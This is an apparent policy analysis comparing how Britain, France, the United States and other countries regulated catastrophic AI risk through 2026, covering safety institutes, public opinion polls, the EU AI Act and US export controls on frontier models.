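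Britain can nevertheless test many of the leading models, because it is a close American ally and the companies trust its institute. This access makes an institute worth more to Britain than to most other countries. Suppose a second country built an equally good institute, but the developers who let it test their models accounted for only 20% of the world's risk. The country would avoid a loss of 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, just enough to cover the institute's cost. France, which did not get early access to Mythos, may have had less reason than Britain to spend heavily on testing.

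Google's ownership of DeepMind may also have made it easier for British ministers to speak about AI's dangers. Britain benefits from DeepMind's jobs and research, but most of the profit goes to an American company, and Britain has no national champion comparable to France's Mistral. British officials share some French worries about American dominance. In 2024, Britain's competition authority promised to keep monitoring partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions and found no other competition authority with such a role in assessing the wider risks of general-purpose AI.

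The alliance also makes passing a law riskier for Britain, because its institute could lose access to American models. Pouget warned in 2024 that countries could easily accept security-focused rules in exchange for access to AI, even if those rules left development in the hands of a few countries. Britain has in effect accepted a voluntary system on similar terms.

The theory therefore predicts Britain's policy quite well: a well-funded institute, no strict law, and a preference for international agreement. It doesn't explain the timing, because Britain had the same laboratory and the same ally before and after Rishi Sunak changed course in spring 2023. Nor does it explain why the United States changed its policy when its lead had not changed.

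### Do safety rules slow innovation?

The race model and the worked example both depend on safety being costly. *To regulate or not* (2019), a later race model, explicitly assumes that developers who take precautions spend more and move more slowly. The paper justified using a model by the lack of sufficient data at the time. Good measurements of what AI safety rules cost are still scarce, so most of the evidence is indirect.

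Some precautions clearly slow companies down. OpenAI gave up a finished product in September 2026 when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and a law with the same safety standard would also have blocked the release. Paperwork is a bigger concern for small companies. The French committee, which supported evaluation, warned that the EU's AI Act could burden them if they had to document their systems by hand.

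Gan's calculations suggest that the delay depends greatly on the rule. In his model, a laboratory that puts half its computing power into research needs 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of machine learning to AI that surpasses all human scientists. If it puts in a quarter, it needs 22.1 months. The delay is small because the laboratory's stock of chips keeps growing, which gives each later stage more computing power. The common rule that would be best for the laboratories as a group extends the period to 69 months, but by Gan's formula they would have to nearly halt research, cutting it to less than 0.1% of their computing power.

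The safety benefits differ just as much. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when the laboratories race. He takes this figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate. The chance would fall to 53.6% if every laboratory had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research, and to 4.1% under the common rule. These numbers depend heavily on his assumptions, but they illustrate why a rule that hardly delays anyone may also leave most of the danger in place.

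Other evidence suggests that many existing rules cost large developers little. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that once a company has paid to build a model, which is the expensive part, it can sell the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents, with detailed risk assessments for European customers and shorter ones for everyone else. They also cite the opposing view that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so companies will find it easier to follow the code worldwide than to build a separate European version. If so, the European rules cost more but also protect people outside Europe.

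Schwab and colleagues place two challengers, Mistral and Cohere, just below the frontier. Mistral works under the EU's AI Act, while Cohere is based in Canada, which has no comparable law. The Act has therefore not prevented a European company from getting about as close to the frontier as a Canadian one. This comparison is weak evidence, since the Act is recent and the companies differ in many other ways.

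Safety can also help a company sell its products. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two developers who share the market in proportion to their speed, but customers abandon a developer who is caught ignoring precautions. If an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, it takes 60% of the market instead of half. A one-in-six chance of being caught is enough to cancel that gain, leaving aside the cost of precautions and any prize for finishing first. In discussing standards, the French committee similarly argued that many markets could stay closed to AI if nobody could show that it worked reliably.

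This commercial incentive is strongest for faults that customers can see. A hospital will drop a diagnostic tool that makes mistakes, but it has little reason to check whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. Testing and reporting rules probably slow large developers only a little, but a rule strict enough to stop a company from building or releasing a dangerous model works by delaying the company.

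### Countries outside the lead

Schwab and colleagues' survey allows a broader test, covering 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosted a frontier developer by the survey's definition. Schwab and colleagues read the original laws, guidelines and strategies published up to 30 July 2026 and recorded each provision on general-purpose AI separately. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, including six of the 136 on evaluating or verifying AI.

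Most of these governments set up institutions to test AI but delayed imposing duties on developers, as the worked example predicts for countries with little reach. Eleven of the jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office could act on what it found. Anton Leicht, an analyst whom Schwab and colleagues cite, concludes that such countries should concentrate on how people use AI, because they have little hope of constraining the companies that build it.

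Canada fits the theory well. It has a challenger company, Cohere, and depends heavily on the United States. Its 2026 strategy, "AI for All", promises to expand the national safety institute, now called the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute, but places no duties on developers. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government's priority was to commercialise AI. The same expert thought Canada's voluntary code mattered little because the major frontier developers had not signed it.

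Japan also tests models without a binding law on their developers, but its government can influence them through what it buys. Companies that want to sell it generative AI must meet testing requirements, and officials check the system again after a major update. A Japanese interviewee said that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey", so counting statutes would understate the pressure on them. A government's purchasing also gives it some influence over foreign developers, but only those that want to sell to it.

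The United Arab Emirates is another challenger, with its own state-backed Falcon models. Most of its provisions on evaluation come from the central bank's guidance to financial firms, non-binding ethics principles, and a certification scheme in a Dubai free zone. The ethics principles rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people, but they do not legally require developers to show that their models won't do so. This is close to what the theory predicts for a country spending heavily to catch up.

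South Korea does not fit this explanation. It has its own developers, such as Naver, and good reason to protect them, yet its Framework Act puts binding duties on companies that build powerful models. Schwab and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how far these duties go, since they list a Korean duty to evaluate models in their detailed findings but say in their abstract that only the EU has one. They do say clearly that the Korean law names no catastrophic risk, so South Korea may have been willing to accept the burden of regulation for reasons that had little to do with catastrophe.

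Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding developer duties in the survey. Neither has a large AI industry, which fits the idea that countries without developers lose little by regulating AI. But neither country had passed its bill by July 2026.

The survey leaves out the United States and China, so it cannot show whether the countries leading in AI behave differently from the rest. It also excludes defence and national security, where governments may do some of their work on catastrophic risk in secret.

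Even so, it shows how differently countries in broadly the same position approach catastrophic risk. Only the EU's code of practice and the British institute's approach to evaluation include tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do. These tests are especially relevant to biological weapons. All five provisions that would require a pre-release assessment of the risk of losing control of a model come from the EU. Guo and Zhang likewise argue that geopolitical rivalry cannot by itself explain why the United States, the EU and China regulate AI so differently.

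Taiwan shows that great leverage over AI does not necessarily lead to rules for it. The French committee reported in 2024 that the Taiwanese company TSMC had 85% of the world market for the most advanced chips, so Taiwan has more power over the supply of AI hardware than Britain or France. Under Taiwan's 2026 risk framework, the authorities in each sector are to classify the dangers of AI, including its use for biological and chemical weapons. But Schwab and colleagues found no Taiwanese provision, binding or voluntary, on evaluating general-purpose models.

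## Do public opinion, state institutions and EU law explain the difference?

A country's place in the AI race leaves much of its attitude to risk unexplained. Britain and France might have differed because British voters were more worried, because the British state was better organised to notice catastrophic risk, or because the EU's AI Act let French ministers leave the subject to Brussels.

### Were British voters more worried?

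If governments follow public opinion on AI risk, the British should already have been more worried than the French before the Bletchley summit. In three large surveys, people in both countries answered the same questions. The polling company Ipsos (2025) surveyed 23,216 adults under 75 online in 30 countries in March and April 2025, and published the results alongside those of its two previous surveys. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center study, interviewed people in Britain and France by telephone between January and April 2025. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed at least 1,000 people online in each of 47 countries around the end of 2024.

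| Survey | Answer | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2023 / 2024 / 2025 | AI products and services make me nervous | 65 / 64 / 61% | 52 / 49 / 50% |
| Same | They make me excited | 42 / 38 / 37% | 36 / 39 / 40% |
| Same | They have more benefits than drawbacks | 46 / 46 / 43% | 37 / 41 / 41% |
| Same, 2025 only | I trust my government to regulate AI responsibly | 39% | 42% |
| Poushter and colleagues, 2025 | More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 39% | 35% |
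| Same | Trust own country to regulate AI effectively | 57% | 47% |
| Same | Trust the EU to do so | 56% | 47% |
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | AI needs regulation | About 80% | 71% |
| Same | Current laws and safeguards are adequate | About a third | About a third |

The question about nervousness fits the theory best, since the British were 11 to 15 points more likely than the French to say they were nervous, a gap too large to be chance. But people in all five countries that Ipsos calls the Anglosphere gave similar answers, from 61% in Britain to 67% in Australia, so the English word "nervous" may just be easier to agree with than its French translation. The British were also slightly more likely than the French to see more benefits than drawbacks, which is hard to square with their being more fearful.

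Pew asked people whether they were more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Nearly half in each country chose "equally", and the share who were more concerned was only four points higher in Britain. With roughly 1,200 interviews per country, chance alone could produce a gap of about that size. The polls also give conflicting results on which public trusts its own authorities more. Ipsos asked about trust in the government and Pew about trust in the country, and someone who dislikes the current ministers may still trust the regulators.

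None of these questions mentions catastrophic risk. People nervous about AI products may be thinking of scams or their jobs. The Melbourne team asked each person about one kind of AI: AI in general, generative AI, AI in human resources, or AI in healthcare. Some of the 80% of Britons who wanted regulation were therefore thinking of AI used in hiring or hospitals.

The timing is stronger evidence against the theory. In 2022, Gillespie and colleagues measured more worry about AI in France than in Britain, with average scores of 2.9 and 2.6. Two years later the scores were almost level, at 3.0 and 2.9. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows a similar pattern in Ipsos data. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 10 points in France and 5 in Britain, which implies 2022 figures of about 31% and 38%. The French therefore had more doubts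 about AI than the British shortly before the French government decided to play down its dangers.

### Did voters care enough to matter?

People can worry about AI when a pollster asks and otherwise hardly think about it. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people in Britain to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, and estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI unprompted. But when pollsters raise the idea of losing control of AI, about 60% of people say it concerns them, according to polls cited in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025).

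Trippenbach and colleagues also draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of Britain, France, Germany, Poland and the United States. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. When the researchers tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the Bletchley summit and rose only in August 2025, after press reports about suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers conclude that when the public gives an issue little weight, elites and institutions decide policy. They want to mobilise the public over AI, so they had no obvious reason to understate its importance to voters.

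This fits what happened in Britain. About four in five people wanted AI regulation, but Labour did not obviously lose votes when it dropped the bill it had promised in the 2024 election. The French were somewhat less keen on regulation than the British, yet they live under one of the world's most extensive AI laws.

Other countries also fit the theory poorly. In the Pew survey, the United States and Italy had the most worried publics, with half of adults more concerned than excited about AI. The American government was then pursuing growth first, and the Italian government had opposed binding rules for models in the AI Act. South Koreans were the least worried, at 16%, yet their country passed binding duties for powerful models. Finland fits the theory better. In the Melbourne study, 86% of Finns favoured regulation, the highest share among the 47 publics, and in 2026 their government helped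 lead an initiative for global rules.

Public opinion may have become more important since then. In a June 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Britain and France, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, according to Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern*. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that the share of people in Britain who found AI products exciting fell to 29% in 2026, while the share who were nervous was little changed at 62%. The British and French governments both paid more attention to AI safety that autumn, and public concern may have encouraged them. But it can't explain why they differed in 2023, when AI mattered much less to voters.

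Public opinion did affect how the French government presented its policy. Macron said in 2018, "If I manage to build trust with my citizens for AI, I'm done". His ministers later gave public trust as a purpose of INESIA, the national evaluation institute. They had reason to worry, because the French were less likely than the British to trust their own country, the EU, the United States or China to regulate AI. Only 21% of French respondents trusted the United States, the lowest share in any of Pew's 25 countries. That distrust also made technological sovereignty easy to justify to the public.

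### Who could put catastrophic risk on the agenda?

If state institutions explain the difference, Britain should have had an office responsible for identifying catastrophic risk, with direct access to the prime minister, and France should not have. This was largely true by late 2023.

| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's office | Launched the Bletchley summit; has housed the AI Security Institute since July 2026 | Set the subject of the 2025 summit; convened the Paris Call meeting |
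| Lead ministry | Science department until July 2026; business ministry now backs British AI firms | Economy ministry |
| Technical expertise | The institute's own staff | Inria and the other three bodies in INESIA |
| Security officials | Intelligence agencies, Home Office | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which includes the cybersecurity agency ANSSI |

Rishi Sunak put Ian Hogarth in charge of the AI taskforce in June 2023, and Hogarth reported directly to him and the technology secretary. The taskforce's advisory board soon included Yoshua Bengio, the deputy national security adviser and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A scientist with an alarming test result could therefore reach the prime minister through one or two people. Élisabeth Borne's committee on generative AI also had direct access to the French government, but none of its 15 members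 was a security official.

In France, the economy ministry had more influence over AI than any comparable ministry in Britain. When Clara Chappaz announced INESIA in January 2025, she was a junior minister under the economy minister, whose full title included "industrial and digital sovereignty". Officials responsible for helping companies grow will tend to see a warning about AI as a possible cost to those companies. British science ministers also wanted growth, but they weren't in charge of industry and finances as well.

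The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security was the French body best placed to warn about dangerous AI. It has technical knowledge through ANSSI, its cybersecurity agency, and would notice a model that helps people attack computer networks or make weapons. But security officials are less familiar with the risk of a model escaping its developers' control, so the French state was better prepared for misuse than for loss of control.

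Eetgerink (2019), in *Governments Are Coming for Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis comparing France and Britain, found that the French state had a closer, longer relationship with its academic researchers, which seemed to improve its understanding of the technology. Britain had excellent researchers, but its government learned less from them. Eetgerink also judged the British government less aware of what it would take for AI to respect equality and pluralism. If technical understanding led governments to worry about catastrophe, France should have worried before Britain. Governments that work closely with scientists also hear their opinions, and few leading AI scientists in France were warning of catastrophe.

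The timing also counts against state institutions as the original cause. Britain's Office for AI was supposed to coordinate work on long-term risks from 2021, but this produced little. Sunak changed the policy first and then created institutions to suit it. In France, Macron convened the Paris Call meeting in November 2026 with much the same ministries and agencies as at the 2025 summit, apart from the new AI authority, ARIANE. Those institutions did not prevent him from giving safety more attention in 2025, since he appointed the summit's organisers and could have given them a different agenda.

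Once a testing institute exists, however, it can keep a government's attention on an issue after the leader who founded it leaves office. Britain has had three prime ministers since the Bletchley summit, and its institute has worked for all of them. The institute's letter of November 2026 gave Andy Burnham evidence to quote to Parliament. France changed its emphasis more than Britain did, although it had the same president throughout. INESIA's researchers work for four separate bodies with other responsibilities, so it is harder for them to give the president a single warning.

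The British arrangement is fragile too, because the institute has no statute of its own and a future prime minister could close it or ignore its letters. Moving it into the prime minister's office brought it closer to power but made it more dependent on the prime minister's interest in its work.

### What does EU law require?

The AI Act places two levels of duty on companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU. All of them must document how they built the model, give information to businesses that use it in their own products, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open models without systemic risk are exempt from the first two duties. Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, have four further duties under Article 55:

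- Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.
- Assess and reduce the systemic risks it could create in the EU.
- Record serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay.
- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack.

A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also include models below the threshold that it considers equally capable.

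The Act defines systemic risk broadly, covering health, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 is more specific. Developers who sign it agree to assess the risk that a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, assist cyberattacks, manipulate people on a large scale, or escape human control. Developers can also comply with the Act in other ways. Mistral signed the code, while Meta refused.

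The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the duties. It can demand documents, test a model or hire independent experts to do so, and order a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, have the model withdrawn, and fine the provider. National regulators can only ask the Commission to use these powers.

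The system still leaves gaps. A company does not need the Commission's approval to release a model. The Act exempts national security uses, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. The code also calls for developers to assess risks during development, but the research exemption could make it harder to act against dangerous experiments inside a laboratory.

### Did Brussels let France concentrate on innovation?

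On this account, France could focus its summit on investment because the EU was already dealing with the dangers. This division of labour is real, since the AI Act is meant to give the whole EU the same rules, and a separate French law on frontier models would have duplicated or clashed with it. The lack of such a law is therefore weak evidence of how seriously French ministers take the risk.

But France tried to weaken the rules in the autumn of 2023, whereas a government that wanted Brussels to handle the risk would have wanted it to have strong powers. After negotiators agreed on binding duties that December, Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. He evidently saw the law as a threat to French innovation.

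The dates also do not fit the idea that France was relying on EU rules. France adopted its innovation-first strategy in 2018, three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. When the Paris summit opened in February 2025, the Act's duties for general-purpose models would not take effect for another six months or be enforceable for another 18.

The AI Act also did little to reassure the public. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in countries under the Act were no more likely to consider AI regulation adequate than people in other advanced economies. The survey ended before any of the Act's duties applied, so this could change. At the time of the Paris summit, though, ministers had little reason to assume that voters felt protected by EU law.

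It is more plausible that the AI Act only made France's existing preference for investment easier to defend. Once France had lost the argument over binding rules, ministers could point to the Act when asked what they were doing about dangerous models, and spend their own time and money on investment.

The same reasoning does not explain Britain's approach well, because the British government used its freedom after Brexit mostly to avoid writing rules of its own. If being outside EU law had pushed it to deal with the risk itself, we would expect it to have written such rules.

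Finland is bound by the same AI Act as France, and still campaigned for global rules. France also became more active after the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. Three months later, Macron brought governments and AI companies to Paris to discuss catastrophic risk, which suggests that the Commission's powers had not led French leaders to think they could ignore it.

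## Why did the United States change its position on AI risk?

American companies built the world's most capable AI models from 2023 to 2026, but the government reversed its policy on those models twice. Joe Biden made developers report on their most powerful models. Donald Trump cancelled that policy in January 2025, and his officials treated safety concerns as an obstacle to winning the AI race. By the summer of 2026, the same administration was deciding which customers could use a new model. The country's lead did not change, so its position in the race cannot by itself explain the reversals.

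*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, calls the outcome a de facto licensing system. Trump had come to office promising to remove much lighter duties than these. In October 2026 the government had not yet published its rules for frontier models, so outsiders did not know which models the rules covered or whether a developer could still share a model with foreign governments.

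### Biden's reporting duties

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold the EU later adopted, had to tell the government about the training, its safeguards against theft of the model, and its safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was only 10²³, because of the risk of engineered pathogens. The other main duty, which French officials resented, concerned cloud companies with foreign customers.

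No known model had reached the higher threshold when Biden signed, and the order gave the government no power to stop a release. The US AI Safety Institute, set up in the Commerce Department at the same time, also relied on companies' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank. Late that year, the US institute and its British counterpart jointly assessed OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Biden's government wanted information about catastrophic risk but did not require companies to delay releases. Congress had not written any of these measures into law, so the next president could undo them without its approval.

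### Repeal, and the push for speed

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republicans had promised the repeal in their election platform six months earlier, so it cannot have been a response to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released the same day. R1 came close to the best American models and alarmed many people in Washington. The change of party explains this reversal well. AI had become more capable since 2023, and a government responding only to the technology would have had no reason to relax its policy.

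Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing" over safety would not win the future of AI. He also suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Mistral's chief executive makes the same accusation, but Vance represented the country whose companies were ahead.

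Officials dropped the language of safety more completely than the work itself. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) welcomed the summit's neglect of existential risk, but wanted governments to keep testing whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and wondered whether the American institute would survive. The institute survived, though Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it kept its voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Britain had made a similar change four months earlier.

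The AI Action Plan of July 2025 followed the same pattern. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance" in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan also directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, which helps explain why some AI safety advocates gave qualified support to many of its recommendations, as Just Security reported.

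Trump's allies also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and California and other states were starting to write their own. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Nearly every Republican senator voted against a measure that the technology industry and the White House's AI advisers wanted. Partisanship explains the repeal of Biden's order, but it did not settle every question about AI, and many Republicans disliked leaving technology companies unregulated.

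After Congress failed to act against state AI laws, Trump signed an executive order against them on 11 December 2025. A president cannot cancel a state's law by order, so he told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The Week cites the threat to sue and the lifting of export controls on AI chips as examples of Trump championing the AI industry.

### Six weeks from Mythos to a cancelled signing

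In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Three days after the model came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and then Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell hurriedly gathered finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks, according to GZERO Media. On 17 April, administration officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The administration had been in a dispute with the company since February, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

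By early May, the White House was considering a formal review of new models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said future AIs might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", meaning approval by the Food and Drug Administration. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that other officials quickly backed away from this. They then prepared a milder order under which developers could volunteer their models for inspection.

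Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on 21 May, with technology executives beside him. David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, called to object, as did Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies developing advanced models. Trump cancelled the signing hours beforehand. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

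### The order of 2 June

Twelve days later, Trump signed a very similar text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He opened it by praising America's refusal to "stifle" innovation with burdensome rules. The order then gave officials 60 days to set up the following scheme:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads classified tests of how well models can hack, and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
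2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building crosses that line.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get it early, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

Trump added a clause stating that nothing in this section authorised compulsory licensing or approval before release.

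The choice of test shows that the administration was worried about hacking. NSA officials measure only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that might escape its developers' control, would fall outside the scheme if it were only mediocre at hacking. Biden's order had covered a wider range of dangers. The June order also promotes AI, through provisions meant to get AI tools quickly to defenders, including rural hospitals and community banks.

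Analysts disagreed about who had won. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took the order as proof that accelerationists still prevailed, because it gave the government 30 days with a model, down from 90 in a leaked draft. The leading developers had also already agreed to let CAISI test their models. But Trump had signed most of what Sacks and the executives had asked him to reject, and their objections had only cut the government's time with a model by 60 days and caused a short delay. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) more perceptively pointed out that a government able to measure when a model has become dangerous has the basis for a compulsory system, even if the order disclaims one.

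### Export controls on Anthropic

The voluntary approach lasted ten days. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a letter from Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. American export law can treat access by a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

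The government acted after Amazon reported that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It added that American and British government testers had helped to probe Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch. Anthropic had an incentive to play down the problem, but if its account is right, a company could submit a model for testing, release it, and be ordered to suspend access three days later.

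Before Lutnick's letter, the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also told companies that using software remotely was not an export. The letter cited the risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but its licence requirement applied to foreigners from every country. It would have covered the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, so the institute's access to American models depended on the American government as well as on the developers. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that administers export controls, later told Congress that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that the law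 required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. By then, Anthropic had promised to give federal authorities new frontier models to test before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to go public and that investors would worry if the government could shut off its products.

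Anthropic wants a law that lets officials block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts, but it complained that Lutnick's letter met none of those conditions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

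On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. There were about 20 partners, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but argued that it should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks.

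The government cleared a broad release by 8 July. It had kept Fable from the public for a total of 18 days and GPT-5.6 for about 12. The delays were short, but they were the first that any administration had imposed on an American developer, and this administration's officials prided themselves on speed. Biden's reporting duties had imposed no delays.

In mid-July, CNBC reported that officials had also taken over from Anthropic and OpenAI in deciding which organisations would get early access to future models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework the June order had called for was ready in August, but that the White House kept it secret.

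Conner had already argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this amounts to licensing. On his account, the government sets the standards for new models, chooses who gets them early and decides when the public may have them, and the controls on Anthropic served as a warning to other companies not to refuse. The Center for American Progress is close to the Democrats, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached the same conclusion in June. The White House is correct that no law requires a company to wait for permission. But the companies behaved that summer as though they needed it, and because the framework is secret, they have little basis for judging when they do not.

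### Which explanation fits?

The table compares the circumstances of the two reversals.

| Possible cause | Before the repeal of January 2025 | Before the measures of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Party in the White House | Changed | Unchanged |
| Appointees | Changed | Sacks had left; Bessent and Susie Wiles had more influence |
| Donors and technology executives | Many wanted light regulation | Several lobbied against the order |
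| Rivalry with China | Strong | Strong |
| AI abilities | Improving gradually | Mythos could attack widely used software |

A change of governing party explains the first reversal but not the second. Donor influence doesn't explain the second either, because Trump went against what Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had asked for. The technology industry was also divided. Amazon set off the action against Anthropic even though it is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

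A change in appointees is a more plausible explanation. Sacks left in late March, about two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, and Tech Brew reports that Bessent and Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took over his role and were more security-minded. Officials might have responded more slowly had Sacks stayed. But his departure did not end his influence, since in May he stopped a signing by speaking to the president by phone. Bessent had been Treasury Secretary since early 2025, and there is little sign that he pressed for controls on AI models before Mythos gave him a reason to fear for the banks.

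Officials cited the rivalry with China more often than any other reason, but they used it to justify both speed and delay, so it does not explain why the government changed from one to the other. Trump cancelled the May signing to protect the American lead. In June, Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models partly because Chinese spies might use them. According to TechCentral.ie, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, wanted tighter restrictions to keep such models out of China, while Wiles and Bessent favoured voluntary early access. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that restrictions would help Chinese companies by slowing American ones.

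The government did not pursue the rivalry very consistently either. According to a remark quoted in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Canadians could not use Fable while the June controls were in force, but American chips for building such models could still reach China through loopholes. In May, an industry source told Axios that the administration might wait for the outcome of a summit with China before deciding on AI. After another summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue on AI with Beijing and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The September and November talks came after the June measures and so can't have caused them, but they make it harder to argue that competition with China rules out every restraint.

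AI's new abilities best explain the timing of the change. Within three days of Mythos's release, two of the country's most senior economic officials were meeting bankers about it, and within a month the White House was discussing reviews that it would have dismissed a year earlier. AI had also improved throughout 2025 without any such effect. Mythos was different because it threatened something that powerful departments already had a duty to protect. For example, it could break into banks, which would worry a Treasury Secretary who had no view on superintelligence.

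Hostility towards Anthropic probably explains why it received an order while OpenAI received a request, but probably not why the government wanted control over both companies' models. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, and Amodei had reportedly refused a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Officials had no comparable dispute with OpenAI, but they restricted it too, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic.

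Voters gave the administration another reason to act. According to CSIS, polls showed large majorities in favour of federal regulation even if it meant somewhat less innovation, and Fortune (2026) reported that much of Trump's movement agreed. With elections due in November, doing nothing about Mythos was politically risky. But Americans were already among the world's most worried publics in 2025, when Trump was removing rules. Public opinion made the change easier but does not explain why it began in April.

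### Security without a change of mind about speed

None of this made the Trump administration safety-oriented. Emil Michael, for example, wanted tighter limits on Mythos-type models in the spring, but in September he was denouncing a campaign of fearmongering about AI. Someone can hold both positions if they see a powerful model as a weapon to keep from enemies and see no great danger in building a stronger one.

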